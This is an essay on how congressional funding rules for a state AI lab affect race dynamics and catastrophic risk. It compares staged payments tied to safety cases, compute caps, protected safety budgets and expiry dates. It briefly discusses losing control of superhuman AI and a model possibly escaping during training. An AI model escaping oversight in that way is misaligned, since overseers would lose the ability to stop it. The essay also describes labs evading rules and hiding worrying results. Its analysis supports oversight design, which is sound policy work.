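In 2026 chips and electricity limited scaling more than money did, so the last two rows fit that year better. A fall in investment could quickly make the first two rows more relevant. NASA's accidents are a good reason to worry about political deadlines, but we can't tell from them how often such deadlines do as much harm as revenue pressure.

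If all four cases were equally likely, the average risk would be 8.6%, slightly higher than under private funding, because doubling the pace adds more risk than halving the risk per step removes. If public money raised the pace by only 50%, the average would be 7.2%, slightly lower than under private funding.

Political pressure could also be worse than the revenue pressure it replaced. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The size of the danger might not deter them. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms the loser of the race as much as the winner, so no country can avoid the harm by letting another go first.

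*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a small test of this kind of behaviour. Pairs of participants raced each other and could make unsafe moves, which sped up their progress but raised the chance of a setback at the end. Participants who had fallen behind were more likely to take the risk. Ministers have more at stake and more advisers than the participants did, but a government that believed China was ahead would face a similar temptation.

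### A fixed sum for several years

A legislature could try to write funding rules that keep the lab in the table's last row. Suppose Congress gave the lab $100 billion for five years and promised no more. The director wouldn't have to sell anything or impress legislators every year.

Scaling would continue, but much more slowly. If the lab spent $20 billion a year on chips, and each dollar bought 30% more computing power each year, its total computing power would grow about ninefold between the end of the first year and the end of the fifth. A lab that quadrupled its computing power every year would grow it 256-fold over the same period.

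The lab could get around the limit by spending the money early. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Berglof and Roland in which a bank exploits a lenient government by asking it for money to rescue bad projects. A state lab could do much the same by starting data centres that cost $130 billion and spending its entire $100 billion on them in two years. Congress would then have to find another $30 billion or leave several of them unfinished. An annual spending cap would make this harder, but a later Congress could raise the cap.

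### Money released on evidence of safety

Congress could also pay in stages. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes checkpoints for a government project to build artificial general intelligence. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe to go on. The checkpoints would come before training, after the first long stage of training, before the project used the model internally, and before the model gained access to any new system. A board of technical experts would have to approve each safety case by a supermajority.

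Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't discuss funding, but Congress could use the same vote to control it, giving the lab money for the next stage only if the board agreed. This check is weakest late in a project, when finishing looks cheaper than stopping.

Staged payments also affect what managers report. According to work by Aghion, Bolton and Fries, summarised by Maskin and Xu, managers of failing banks hide bad loans if they expect to be dismissed, but exaggerate their losses to get a bigger rescue if they expect to keep their jobs. Likewise, a lab director who would lose her job over a failed safety case has a reason to hide a worrying test result, while one who got extra money for every problem might keep finding more.

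Funding staff and computing separately could reduce both temptations. A fixed sum would cover salaries and safety work whether or not the lab was training a model, and only the money for more computing would depend on the board's vote. The director could then stop a training run without dismissing anyone, but she wouldn't receive a bonus for stopping.

The board would also need real power. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to make its decisions binding, but most of her precedents have less authority. The Manhattan Project's Interim Committee only gave advice. The board that oversees safety at American nuclear-weapons sites can inspect them and demand a reply, but the Energy Department doesn't have to accept its recommendations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power stations, comes closer to the authority she proposes. Even a board with binding authority would offer little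 protection if the President filled it with allies or Congress suspended its votes in an emergency.

Maskin and Xu's survey suggests two other ways to make a refusal more credible. One is to divide the funding, as with separate lenders, perhaps among several allied governments. The other is to limit what the government knows, since Schmidt argues that a government with too much inside information about a firm can't hold it to its budget. Congress could keep the experts who judge a model's dangers apart from the officials who know how valuable it would be when finished. But allies could get around the first measure by agreeing among themselves, and the second would be hard to maintain because officials would soon ask what the model could do.

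### A limit on computing power

Congress could write the training limit that Schneier and Sanders want into law by capping the number of chips the lab uses or the computing that goes into any one model. A cap would restrain scaling directly, even if the lab had plenty of money.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares several rules by what a regulator would have to observe. A cap on computing is easier to check than a cap on risk because chips are fairly easy to detect and count. To enforce a risk cap, such as the AI Futures Project's example of 1% per company each month, outside experts would have to estimate the risk itself. But a computing cap doesn't hold risk at a set level, and the risk would be higher than expected if safety research turned out to be less productive.

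Researchers also keep finding ways to get better models from the same chips. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore uses "effective compute", which counts these improvements along with the hardware, to decide when teams must report on a model. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework already called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled, Anthropic's when it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's when it rose sixfold. A cap on effective compute would be harder to get around through better software, but easier to dispute, because nobody can count it the way they can count chips. The lab could also avoid the limit by having a private contractor train a model, unless the law covered contractors.

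### A protected budget for safety

A law that reserved part of the lab's computing for safety research would work much better alongside a limit on computing. In Gan's model of three racing labs, raising the safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The chance doesn't fall further because the labs respond by moving faster, raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75% and leaving nothing for customers. If the labs also follow a common rule on pace, the same safety share lowers the chance to about 4%.

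In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that labs should do more safety research early, because what they learn protects every later model. When the extra computing is diverted from serving customers and the pace of other research doesn't change, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. A state lab that no longer needed customers could make that shift more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI.

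The main way to evade the rule would be to relabel other research as safety research. The two are hard to tell apart, and some safety work also makes models more capable. A lab could also meet the rule's terms while moving its best people to other work. Voluntary commitments have not worked well. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI over four years, but by 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse described that programme as abandoned. A law would be harder to drop, but Congress could still redefine safety research or transfer the money when another project ran over budget.

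### An expiry date and the option to stop

Congress could make the lab's funding and legal authority end after three years unless it voted to renew them. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes a pause, after which development resumes automatically, from a moratorium, which continues until society decides to lift it. By the same reasoning, the lab's funding should expire but the limit on its computing should not, so that if Congress does nothing, the lab stops rather than continuing without a limit.

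Congress could defeat the purpose of an expiry date by repeatedly passing short extensions without reviewing the lab's work. The date could also become a deadline for the lab, since a director who faced a vote in March would want an impressive model by February. Promising to pay staff for a year if Congress refused to renew the funding would protect them from sudden dismissal, but it would not protect the director's reputation.

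Hastings-Woodhouse wants to keep the option of stopping because nobody knows how hard it will be to control AI that is smarter than people, and losing control could be irreversible. She thinks researchers may be unable to make a convincing safety case for such a system before training it, so a careful project should expect to pause. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

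A single state project would have no American rivals, but the people running it might still fear China. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that some Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that exaggerated reports of German progress had made them less cautious. She would separate the office that tracked China's progress from the people building AI, so that the builders couldn't exaggerate the threat to justify moving faster. She also wants a national laboratory to develop ways of checking whether another country has stopped, which would make an agreement with China more practical.

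When to stop is also disputed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the interests of people alive today, many of whom might live longer with the help of advanced AI. Under many of the assumptions he tries, it is best to develop the technology quickly and pause briefly before deploying it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause can do harm. On his view, the last payment, for deployment, would be the most important one to withhold. Hastings-Woodhouse would answer that a sufficiently capable model might escape during training, before anyone reached that decision.

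In the first example, if working checkpoints caught three in every five dangerous models before any harm occurred, the risk per step would fall from 2% to 0.8%. The lab could then build models up to 2.5 times as fast without raising the total risk. If the board approved every model because officials were afraid of falling behind, the risk per step would stay at 2%, and taking ten steps instead of four would raise the total risk from 7.8% to about 18%.
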